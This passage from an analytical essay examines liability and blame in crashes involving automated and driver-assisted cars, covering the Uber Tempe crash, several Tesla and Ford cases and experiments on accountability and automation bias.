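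### Whether manufacturer liability would slow innovation

Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, describe manufacturers' worries about liability as one of the greatest obstacles to introducing self-driving cars faster, and think these worries are justified. If automated cars are safer than human drivers, delaying them leads to more deaths. A manufacturer would have to pay for the crashes its cars still cause but would receive nothing for the crashes they prevent.

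A manufacturer liable for the injuries its automated cars cause could pass the cost on to its customers. Suppose that over a given distance, human drivers injure 100 people and automated cars injure 20. Drivers already pay for many of the 100 injuries through their insurance premiums. The manufacturer would add the cost of the 20 injuries to the price of the car, and the owner could drop most of her liability cover. The safer car would then have a cost advantage.

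Placing liability on the company works less well if courts award much more against it than they would against a driver. The $200 million in punitive damages in the Key Largo case is far more than most drivers could pay. Some carmakers have already pulled back from Level 3 because they might face claims after a failed handover. That could be a loss, or the law could be working as intended, because a product should not be on sale if the harm from its crashes outweighs its benefits.

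Abraham and Rabin expect their fund to deter very little development, because the potential profits are large and regular payments are easier to plan for than lawsuits. Companies have since launched driverless taxis in several American cities under ordinary liability law. These launches are encouraging, but they do not show how many products other companies abandoned.

The law professor Mark Geistfeld has proposed a compromise for the transition to automated cars. A manufacturer would not be liable for a design defect if testing showed that its car was at least twice as safe as a conventional one and it had warned buyers about the remaining risks. Abraham and Rabin think this standard is too low, since forecasts suggest that automation could cut accidents by 80% to 90%. They compare such a car to a chainsaw with a poor trigger guard, which may be defective even if it is twice as safe as a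 saw with no guard. The rule would also give manufacturers less reason to keep improving a car that had already passed the test.

### Careless users

If somebody else pays for accidents, users may take less care. Posner cites research suggesting that workers' compensation may have increased injuries by making workers less careful. He also cites studies finding that negligence liability reduces accidents, including car accidents, partly because it raises the insurance premiums of people who cause them. These studies are a serious objection to removing the user's liability completely.

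Few proposals go that far. Abraham and Rabin would exclude injuries that result from an owner's negligence, such as failing to install software updates, and would require the fund to prove that negligence. The British immunity ends when a user ignores a takeover request for too long. These exceptions bring back some of the disputes about fault that manufacturer liability was supposed to avoid. Such disputes would be rare with a car that never needs a human driver, but common with a Level 2 car, whose driver is supposed to watch the road throughout.

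Manufacturers can also design products to reduce the harm from careless use. *Principles for product liability with application to AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a company can change a design once, whereas every user would have to be careful all the time. Suppose that extra care costs each of 100,000 drivers $20 a year, or $2 million in total. A $500,000 change to the car's attention monitoring that prevented the same crashes would be much cheaper. Abraham and Rabin raise a similar question about conventional cars, since manufacturers know that some people will speed, yet can sell cars that reach 120 miles per hour without facing liability for the design.

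The same post argues that this reasoning does not extend to malicious users. People can easily avoid misusing a machine on purpose, but it is very hard to design one that can stop someone who keeps looking for ways around its protections. A driver who hangs a weight on the steering wheel to fool the monitoring system is more like a malicious user than a careless one, and it makes sense for her to bear most of the liability.

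Liability is harder to assign when a driver drops a phone and bends down to find it, as George McGee did. He could easily have left it on the floor, while Tesla could have predicted that some drivers would look away and designed its system accordingly. If both precautions were easy, the economic argument supports liability for both parties. It supports much less liability for a driver who was trying to watch the road but whose mind wandered after forty uneventful minutes, because staying attentive for that long may be hard.

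## Who is blamed in crashes with automated driving

If Elish is right, we would expect the person in the driver's seat to get more of the blame for a crash than her control over the car justifies. The Arizona crash that Elish discussed is a good test of this, because federal investigators later worked out what the software and the safety driver were each doing in the last six seconds before impact.

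### Uber's test car in Tempe

Just before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo fitted with Uber's driving software was approaching her at about 44 miles per hour, with safety driver Rafaela Vasquez behind the wheel.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, compared the car's logs with video from a camera pointed at Vasquez. The sequence below comes from the NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

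| Seconds before impact | The software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
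| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back its brakes for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when Vasquez steers | Turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour and killed her. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was moving across the road. Its designers had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, even though Uber trained its safety drivers to look out for them.

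Uber built in the one-second pause because its engineers worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that did not exist. When a situation called for very hard braking, the software waited while it checked the hazard or the safety driver took over. It did not sound an alert when the pause began. If hard braking could no longer prevent the collision after the pause, the software slowed the car only gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. By a simple calculation, braking at the software's maximum from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed to below 20 miles per hour, if the brakes had responded at once.

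The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber switched it off whenever its software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for choosing between their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. With its braking system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also found that a standard Volvo avoided a dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and ran both systems together.

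Vasquez had a television show streaming on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including 23 times in the last three minutes. She started the stream about three minutes before reaching a public road, so she did not start it out of boredom on that trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its logs contradicted her. Newsday (2023) reported that her lawyers later said she had been reading a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

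The driver's inattention made a difference. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start braking in time.

But Uber had made inattention more likely. Until autumn 2017 it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record what the software did. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Uber filmed its safety drivers but rarely watched the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it still caught 18 of them breaking its phone ban and dismissed nine. A fuller review would probably have caught more. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's videos before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving and had received a performance reward a few months earlier.

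The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. It also described Vasquez's distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency", in which people monitor a machine less carefully because it rarely fails. The ranking is awkward because the main cause was a lapse that Uber should have expected given how it ran its tests.

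### One prosecution and one settlement

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to a neighbouring county to avoid a conflict of interest. Polk (2019), the neighbouring county's chief prosecutor, wrote in a March letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but gave no reasons. She recommended that the police ask an expert what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen, and returned the case to the first office. The NTSB adopted its findings on Uber's safety culture eight months later.

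Prosecutors then charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame, because a crash was only a matter of time without a second employee in the car. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", Newsday reports.

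Uber had settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. Fortune (2018) pointed out that this removed the chance that a court would set a precedent on liability for autonomous cars. The settlement also meant that no jury divided the responsibility between Uber and Vasquez.

Vasquez is only partly a moral crumple zone. She could easily have left the show off, and her sentence was mild for a fatal crash. But she was the only person to receive a criminal penalty. Nobody who decided to remove the second employee or switch off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking had to defend that decision at trial.

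### Kevin Aziz Riad and the red light in Gardena

On 29 December 2019, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot left a motorway near Los Angeles at 74 miles per hour, ran a red light in Gardena and hit a Honda Civic. Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez, who were in the Civic, died at the scene. The Tesla's driver was Kevin Aziz Riad.

Riad had switched on Autopilot about 20 minutes before the crash, according to Courthouse News. ABC7's *Driver of Tesla on autopilot must stand trial for crash* reports that a Tesla engineer testified that sensors had registered a hand on the steering wheel, but nobody had braked in the six minutes before the crash. Riad therefore seems to have passed the car's check that he was paying attention. Autopilot did not respond to traffic lights at that time, so the car did not malfunction in the ordinary sense. It kept steering on a street it was not equipped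 for, and Riad did not stop it.

Prosecutors charged the Tesla driver in October 2021 with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. Krisher and Dazio (2022) report that he appeared to be the first person in the United States to face a felony charge over a fatal crash involving partly automated driving, and that the charging documents did not mention Autopilot. He pleaded no contest, accepting conviction without admitting guilt. He faced more than seven years in prison but received two years of probation, according to Autobody News' *Tesla Driver in Fatal Model S Crash in CA Gets Probation*. The conditions included 90 days of house arrest and 100 hours of community service, according to The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Driver Receives Felony For Fatal Autopilot Collision*.

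In December 2023 a judge ordered Riad to pay the families about $23,000. On the same day Tesla recalled more than 2 million cars to fix the system that is supposed to keep drivers attentive (Fortune, *Tesla driver who killed 2 people while using autopilot must pay $23,000*, 2023). A lawyer for Alcazar Lopez's family said the crash would probably not have happened if Tesla had limited Autopilot to motorways.

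In an Associated Press story that Carrier Management (2023) republished, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, said that people should answer for failing to control a two-ton vehicle, but that there was no evidence Riad intended to kill anyone. He considered both arguments correct and said the law has to balance them. He also thought one could fault Tesla's engineers, who should know that drivers will come to trust such a system too much. Lorena Ochoa, Alcazar Lopez's spouse, blamed both Riad and Tesla and wanted harsher consequences for each.

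In the civil case, Tesla settled with the plaintiffs on confidential terms in September 2025, about a month before the trial, while the claim against Riad and some other defendants was due to continue (Carrier Management, 2025). Tesla may have paid far more than Riad ever could, but the public cannot look up the amount or the reasons for it, whereas Riad's conviction and restitution order are on the public record. A confidential settlement can compensate victims fairly and still leave the driver as the only person with any recorded fault.

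### The jury's split in *Benavides v. Tesla*

The Key Largo crash that killed Naibel Benavides is unusual because the carmaker, Tesla, went to trial and lost. It had rejected an offer to settle for $60 million.

George McGee, the Tesla driver, was no longer a party to the case, and every percentage point of fault the jury assigned him saved Tesla about $1.3 million. Lawyers call shifting fault onto someone who is no longer a party "blaming the empty chair", because that person has no lawyer in court to argue back. Tesla insisted that McGee was solely at fault, and the jury gave him two thirds of the blame.

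The plaintiffs' case depended partly on the claim that Tesla had misled the driver. Their lawyer told reporters that Tesla had designed Autopilot only for controlled-access highways but let people use it elsewhere, and that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had said it drove better than humans (KION, 2025).

The claim supported the allegation that Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly, and it also answered the defence that McGee's recklessness was the real cause. If Tesla's publicity led drivers to think the car would drive safely on its own, Tesla should have expected one of them to bend down for a phone. McGee testified that he had trusted the car to warn him and brake if it detected something ahead.

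Tesla's best reply was that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, and that this overrode the car's automatic speed control, so the car would not have slowed for the parked Chevrolet however well it had detected it. The plaintiffs then needed a different link between Autopilot and the crash. They could argue that automatic steering made McGee feel safe enough to look away, which is plausible but hard to prove. A simpler argument, which does not depend on what McGee believed, is that Autopilot should not have worked on that road at all. Without Autopilot, he might still have reached for the phone, but he would have had a more obvious reason not to.

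### The punitive damages

Florida juries can award punitive damages only if there is clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, which is harder to prove than an ordinary defect. The percentages of fault did not reduce the punitive award, so Tesla owes almost three times McGee's share of the damages, even though the jury found him twice as responsible for the crash.

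The judge told the jury not to choose an amount that would ruin Tesla. Hanson Bridgett (2025), a law firm, argues that the award is hard to call unreasonable for a company worth about $1 trillion. The firm miscalculates the award as a percentage of the company's value, but the correct figure is only 0.02%.

Before the trial, the two sides agreed to cap punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. Michigan Public (2025) reports that they disagree about which compensatory damages count. Tesla counts only its own $43 million share, which would limit punitive damages to $129 million and the total to $172 million. The plaintiffs count all $129 million, which would set the cap at $387 million and leave the jury's $200 million punitive award in place.

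### The arguments on appeal

The case is now before the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. According to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*, Tesla blames the crash on McGee's recklessness and told Reuters that carmakers do not "insure the world against harm" from reckless drivers and that the punitive damages should be zero.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and others supporting Tesla say the $243 million crash verdict against the company could discourage innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). A manufacturers' association that also supports Tesla objects that the verdict punishes carmakers for failing to prevent other people's recklessness (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). The attorneys general of three states have asked the court to throw out the verdict,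 or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. They say the trial judge failed to apply a limit in Florida law, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (2026).

The plaintiffs answer that the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that Tesla had misled McGee and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers adds that liability encourages innovation by rewarding safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Neither side's claim about innovation bears much on whether this Autopilot was defective in 2019.

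The punitive award looks more vulnerable on appeal than the 33% finding. Appeal judges usually accept a jury's findings of fact if the evidence could reasonably support them, but they interpret legal caps for themselves. The judges in this case had not ruled by November 2026, when Tesla was still urging them to vacate the verdict, according to Curley. A bill in Florida's legislature to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems stalled in March 2026, though its sponsor could reintroduce it.

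### Ford's BlueCruise in Philadelphia

On 3 March 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit two stopped cars on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, killing two men. The driver was using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system. Pennsylvania State Police said she was drunk. They charged her with offences including homicide by vehicle while driving under the influence, and did not charge Ford.

BlueCruise already had the two safeguards that critics wanted Tesla to adopt. It works only on mapped, divided highways, and it uses an infrared camera to check whether the driver is watching the road, though the camera cannot detect whether the driver is sober.

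About a week earlier, another Mach-E on BlueCruise had hit a stationary car on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the driver of the stationary car. NHTSA opened an investigation and reported that Ford's cruise control ignores stationary objects at 62 miles per hour or more, to avoid braking for false alarms. Ford's engineers, like Uber's, accepted that the system would miss some real hazards and relied on the driver to brake for them.

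A drunk driver is a poor example of a moral crumple zone, because she could have chosen not to drive and a sober driver might have braked in time. But two similar crashes in about a week suggest that the system's limits also mattered, and a prosecution for drunk driving is unlikely to examine those limits closely.

### A sleeping passenger in Hangzhou

A Chinese court has treated a man as the driver even though he had left the driver's seat. After drinking, he switched on his car's Level 2 system in Hangzhou, used an add-on device to bypass the check that he was holding the wheel, moved to the passenger seat and fell asleep. Nobody was hurt. The court convicted him of dangerous driving, and in February 2026 the Supreme People's Court published the judgment as a guiding case, which lower courts should consult in similar cases.

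Under this principle, a person who switches on driver assistance remains the driver. That is easy to accept when the person went to sleep beside an empty driver's seat, and it prevents drunk drivers from avoiding liability by saying that the car was driving. It is harsher on a sober person who was trying to supervise and missed a hazard, because she would have the same legal status with much less fault. China's draft traffic law would move liability to the carmaker only at higher levels of automation.

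### How onlookers divide the blame

Lawyers, plea bargains and insurance affect the outcomes of court cases, so psychologists have tested blame more directly. In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked online participants to read about a car that had killed a pedestrian.

Each car had a primary driver, who controlled it, and a secondary driver, who could override the primary one. The researchers varied whether each was a human or a machine. A machine with a human as backup resembles Autopilot, while a human with a machine as backup resembles a car with automatic emergency braking. In some stories, the primary driver was on a safe course and the secondary driver swerved into a pedestrian, so only the secondary driver made a mistake. In others, the primary driver headed for a pedestrian and the secondary driver failed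 to intervene, so both made mistakes.

In a study by Awad and colleagues, when only one driver had made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. When a human and a machine had both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human. The researchers concluded that juries might be too lenient with faulty automation, and that regulation might work better than leaving safety standards to the courts.

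Niek Beckers and colleagues (2022) came closer to Elish's concern in *Drivers of Partially Automated Vehicles Are Blamed for Crashes That They Cannot Reasonably Avoid*. Their participants recognised that automation had made the crash harder for the driver to avoid, but still blamed her more than the car or its manufacturer. This rules out the simplest explanation for crumple zones, that people do not know how little the driver could do. Explaining the limits of human attention to a jury may therefore change its verdict less than a defence lawyer would hope.

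Other studies found the opposite bias. In *Blaming Automated Vehicles in Difficult Situations*, Matija Franklin, Awad and David Lagnado (2021) found that participants took the difficulty of the situation into account but blamed automated cars more than human drivers for mistakes. In *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation*, Peng Liu and Yong Du (2022) found that people judged a crash more harshly when the automation caused it than when the human did, and thought the victim deserved more compensation.

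These results can partly be reconciled. People seem to dislike a mistake more when a machine makes it, but they put much of the blame on a careless human supervisor if there is one, which may be why they judge a supervised machine more leniently than one acting alone. The study by Liu and Du still conflicts with Awad's finding that people blame a human and a machine similarly when only one of them makes a mistake. Differences between the stories or the participants may explain the conflict.

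All of these experiments used short written stories that told participants who had made a mistake, which is usually what the two sides dispute in a real trial. Participants' judgments also had no consequences for real people. The *Benavides* jury heard weeks of evidence and blamed the driver more than the car, which matches the pattern that Awad and colleagues described. They had feared that blaming the human more would let the company off, but the same jury imposed $200 million in punitive damages on the manufacturer.

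### Prosecutors and civil juries

In the American and Chinese criminal cases, prosecutors pursued only the person who was supposed to be driving. That fits Elish's prediction about who takes the blame, but it does not establish that the choice was unfair. Vasquez was watching a screen, the Philadelphia driver was drunk, according to police, and the Hangzhou driver had gone to sleep. Riad is the most sympathetic of the four, because he had a hand on the wheel, according to the court record, and the reported testimony includes no evidence of a phone or alcohol. But he went through a red light at 74 miles per hour.

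Criminal law is part of the reason. A prosecutor can often use a video and a speed reading to prove that a driver was reckless. To convict an American company of a similar offence, she would normally have to show that an employee committed it while acting for the company. The decisions that made the Tempe crash more likely came from several people, each of whom could say that someone else was responsible for the remaining risk. French prosecutors and judges took on this problem after the crash of Air France 447, so it can be solved.

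The company is a much easier target in a civil suit. A victim can show that Autopilot was defective without proving that anyone at Tesla was reckless, and Tesla can pay a judgment that would bankrupt McGee. The same crash can therefore leave the driver with a criminal record and the manufacturer owing large damages.

But civil juries have not always found Tesla liable. In April 2023 a Los Angeles jury found the company not at fault after Justine Hsu claimed that Autopilot had steered her into a median (Nayak and Schneider, 2023, *Driver who claimed Tesla's Autopilot caused a crash*). Six months later Tesla won a trial over the death of Micah Lee, whose car left a freeway and hit a tree. Tesla argued that Lee had been drinking and that there was no evidence he had switched on Autopilot (Fortune, 2023). In both cases the person behind the wheel was among those harmed, whereas Benavides was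 a bystander who had never agreed to use Autopilot. Jurors may be more willing to blame a manufacturer when the victim had no part in the driving.

### The crashes that nobody hears about

The famous cases don't reliably show how often drivers are blamed. Tesla has reached confidential settlements in several lawsuits over fatal crashes, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Another Fatal Crash Lawsuit Ahead of Jury Trial* (2025). Axios' *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot crash lawsuit* (2024) reports that Tesla settled one of these, over the 2018 death of an Apple engineer, in the week the trial was due to start. Courts have dismissed many other claims, according to Local 10's *Miami federal jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* (2025).

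Manufacturers have good reasons to settle cases they expect to lose, which would make verdicts look more favourable to them than the underlying crashes justify. Lawyers who work for a share of the winnings have reasons to reject weak claims, which would have the opposite effect. The cases that reach a jury are often those in which the two sides predicted very different outcomes, as they clearly did in *Benavides*.

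By August 2023, regulators were examining at least 35 crashes and 17 deaths since 2016 that involved Tesla's driver assistance, according to Carrier Management, yet Riad's appeared to be the first felony case against a driver using such a system. This suggests that criminal blame is unusual, even allowing for the Tesla drivers who died and could not be prosecuted. Prosecutors are also more likely to charge drivers whose carelessness is obvious, so the drivers they charge probably behaved worse than most who crash with the system on.

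Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain crashes involving driver assistance. These reports are a broader starting point for research than newspaper coverage, but they do not record whether prosecutors charged the driver, what the driver's insurer paid, or whether the manufacturer settled. Researchers would have to match the reports with court files and police records, and they would need the companies' cooperation to study confidential settlements.

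## Experiments on accountability and over-reliance on automation

Court records show whom people blame after an accident, but not whether the prospect of blame made anyone more careful beforehand. Psychologists have studied that question in simulated flights since the 1990s, mostly with students as pilots. They rarely threaten participants with a penalty and instead tell them that they will have to explain themselves afterwards, which makes them accountable but not liable.

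### What people miss when a machine helps them

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that shows how many errors people make without accountability. In it, 80 students each completed eight short simulated flights. They followed a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. Skitka told these students that the aid sometimes made mistakes but that the gauges and the map never did.

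The flights contained 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, stayed silent for six and gave a wrong instruction for six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. The students with the aid also followed 3.92 of its six wrong instructions on average, although they could have caught each one by checking the gauges or the map. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

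Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. They gained about eleven responses on the events that the aid handled correctly and lost about six on the other twelve, so a sensible employer would install it. A court, however, would hear only about events like those twelve, because people don't sue when an overseer responds correctly and on time. In each of those cases a person working without the aid would almost certainly have done better, which makes the overseer look careless even though she and the aid together do better overall than her predecessors did without it.

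Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (correlation 0.44) and more commission errors (correlation 0.66). This fits the agency argument for liability, which assumes that people check less when they feel the machine has taken over the job.

In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tried to reduce the errors in other ways. She had 48 students fly alone and 96 fly in pairs, with a co-pilot who shared the monitoring. Some students were told that they must verify every instruction, and others were also taught about automation bias. Half saw the word "Verify" beside each of the aid's instructions. None of this significantly reduced omission errors, although in the version that Skitka and her colleagues later published, teaching students about automation bias did reduce commission errors. The co-pilot result is a reason not to assume that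 two people catch more than one. It is less relevant to Uber's decision to remove the second employee from its test cars, because Skitka's co-pilots were also doing multiplication problems, whereas Uber's second employee had freed the driver to watch the road.

More recent work shows that people can also trust machines too little. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave AI predictions too little weight, largely because they were overconfident in their own judgement. But they also made less effort when the AI was confident, so people can underrate an AI and still rely on it in place of their own checking.

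### Making students answer for their performance

The best-known evidence that accountability helps is *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), by Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. They used a similar flight task and told some students that they would afterwards have to justify either their overall performance, the accuracy of their responses to events, their response speed or how well they followed the target. Other students did not have to justify anything.

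Students held accountable for their overall performance or their accuracy made significantly fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for speed or for following the target did not reduce these errors. This makes sense, since a student who expects questions about her steering has no extra reason to look at the gauges. Similarly, a loan reviewer whose manager asks every Friday how many cases she closed is accountable for her speed, which may not make her more accurate.

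Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, found that accountability helped in a different task. They had 52 undergraduates identify targets in a simulated combat exercise with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. Accountability seems to have helped most when the aid was less reliable, which is when a human check is most valuable.

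An experimenter in the room may also have kept people alert. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, tested this with 40 people who played a resource-sharing game with an automated partner while no authority figure was present. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed nobody was collecting data. The two groups differed significantly on three of eleven measures: how much they shared, their own score and the partner's score. They did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, which was meant to check whether the manipulation had worked. Wilkins calls the results inconclusive. This is reasonable because a study that tests eleven measures on 40 people can easily produce a difference by chance.

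These experiments compare some accountability with almost none. The students who were not held accountable had nothing to lose, and some thought that nobody would see what they did. Few working overseers are in that position. A radiologist already answers to a head of department and a professional body, and she does not want to harm her patients, so a new liability rule would add to the accountability she has. A test with professionals comes closer to her situation.

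### Pilots who already felt accountable

In a study published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested whether accountability affected how airline pilots relied on automation in a flight simulator. The scenarios included failures that the automation did not report and prompts that the other instruments contradicted. Making some of the pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance.

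The researchers then looked at the pilots' self-reports. Pilots from any group who reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were significantly more likely to double-check it against other cues, and they made fewer errors.

The study does not establish that feeling accountable makes pilots check. The researchers did not decide which pilots would feel accountable, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. A conscientious temperament, for example, might lead a pilot both to feel accountable and to check her instruments, in which case making a careless colleague feel accountable would not make him check. Checking could also affect how accountable pilots feel. A pilot who has just caught the autopilot making a mistake may leave the simulator feeling in charge, while one who missed it may prefer to think that catching it was the computer's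 job. The researchers also ran this analysis after they found no effect in the planned comparison, which makes a chance result more likely.

The pilots' reports were not entirely reliable either. When they described how they had made their decisions, they often remembered seeing confirming cues that had never appeared. They might also have falsely remembered feeling responsible. Such false memories are a problem for courts as well, because an honest pilot could mistakenly testify that the instruments had confirmed what the automation told her.

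Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, reported that people who perceived themselves as accountable were less prone to automation bias, in two groups of participants. That finding also concerns perceived accountability, so it leaves the same doubt about whether accountability caused the difference.

The experiment with pilots does not prove that imposed accountability is useless for professionals. The sample was small, so a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed. The manipulation may also have failed because the pilots were already about as accountable as people can be. Either way, a legislator who imposes a duty on pilots is doing roughly what the experimenters did, and has no direct way to create the feeling of accountability that was associated with better checking.

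### When accountability improves thinking

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the wider research on accountability in 1999 and concluded that only some kinds make people think harder. The person must learn that she is accountable before she forms an opinion, because if she learns afterwards, she tends to defend the opinion she already has. She should not know what the audience she answers to thinks, or she may adopt its view. The audience should want accuracy, care more about how she reasoned than about a particular result, be reasonably well informed, and have a legitimate reason to ask about her reasoning.

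Suppose a hospital director has publicly praised a new diagnostic program. A doctor who must explain her decisions to him knows which answer will please him, and her easiest preparation is to agree with the program. If she had to explain them to a panel whose opinion of the program she did not know, she would need reasons that could persuade either a sceptic or an enthusiast.

In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla compare decisions about running a business with decisions about what to report, for which managers are more accountable to others. They note that accountability often produces more effort and better decisions, but that anticipating what a third party prefers can make decisions worse. They therefore study whether a manager who knows how accurate her adviser is relies on a human and an algorithm differently in the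 two settings. In financial reporting, she has to consider both whether the advice is right and how it will look to the people who read the accounts.

A lawsuit meets some of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. An overseer can know from her first day that she might be sued, she cannot know what a future jury will think, and the victim has a right to ask for an explanation. But jurors may know little about reading scans, and they hear the case only because something went wrong. In principle, negligence law judges the overseer's conduct and not its result, but jurors who have seen a tumour circled on an enlarged image may find it hard to imagine how the scan looked before anyone knew where the tumour was.

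### Process and outcome accountability

Researchers distinguish process accountability, in which people are judged on how they made a decision, from outcome accountability, in which they are judged on how it turned out. A doctor under process accountability might have to show that she looked at the scan before opening the diagnostic program's report, while under outcome accountability she would be judged only on whether her diagnosis was correct.

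Early experiments favoured holding people accountable for their decision process rather than for the outcome. In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw found that people who expected to be judged on their decision strategy were less inclined to keep putting money into a failing choice than people who expected to be judged on the result. Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates reported in 1996 that process accountability led to better judgments than outcome accountability. One explanation is that outcomes depend partly on luck, so worrying about them adds stress without helping people see what to do differently.

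A much larger experiment reached a different result. Over ten months, more than a thousand people made forecasts in a tournament whose organisers randomly assigned them to process accountability, outcome accountability, both, or neither. Accountable forecasters were more accurate than the others. Outcome accountability improved accuracy more than process accountability did, and the gap grew over time. Process accountability, however, led forecasters to share more useful knowledge, which improved the accuracy of people who observed them. Combining the two produced better forecasts than process accountability alone and more knowledge-sharing than outcome accountability alone.

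These results are easier to reconcile if one considers how often people find out whether they were right. Forecasters in a tournament make many predictions that are soon tested, so they can learn from their mistakes. An overseer of a reliable machine gets much less feedback. Suppose an AI system makes one wrong decision in every 1,000 and a reviewer handles 200 decisions a year. The chance that none of those decisions is wrong is about 82%. If she approved everything without reading it, her record for the year would most likely be perfect, the same as that of a colleague who read every file.

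Outcome accountability therefore suits work in which errors are common or come to light quickly. In most oversight work, errors are rare and slow to come to light, which is a reason to examine how the reviewer works. A manager could ask her to explain ten randomly chosen decisions a month, or slip in a few files with known errors and see whether she finds them. Planting errors makes failures frequent enough to learn from. Airport security agencies already do this by projecting images of fake weapons onto the X-rays of real luggage.

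### Telling recruiters that they are responsible

The simplest way to make people accountable is to tell them that they are. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested this with 93 people, most of them psychology students, who acted as recruiters. For each of two jobs, participants had up to ten minutes to choose the best five of ten applicants. A dashboard rated the applicants, but in each set the researchers had made it overrate two who lacked an essential requirement and underrate one whose academic title it had not recognised. Participants could discover these errors only by opening more detailed pages.

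One group received only basic instructions. Another group also read that similar systems had made errors and that checking was essential. A responsibility group read instead that European data protection law restricts purely automated decisions, and that they had to verify the dashboard's ratings, were responsible for the choice, and would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

| | Basic instructions | Warned about errors | Told they were responsible |
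|---|---|---|---|
| Felt responsible (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.70 | 3.50 |
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.32 | 15.18 | 10.47 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, first job (out of 5) | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, second job (out of 5) | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The notice about responsibility made people feel more responsible, but they did not check significantly more than people who had received only the basic instructions. The warning about errors increased checking on some measures. Neither message significantly improved the choices, though every group did so well that there was little room for improvement. The warned group rated their decisions more highly than the basic group did, even though those decisions were not significantly better.

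Participants who opened more of the detailed pages chose better applicants, so checking was probably worthwhile, but feeling responsible was not enough to make people check. One possible reason is that the notice told them only who would be at fault for a mistake, while the warning told them what to look for.

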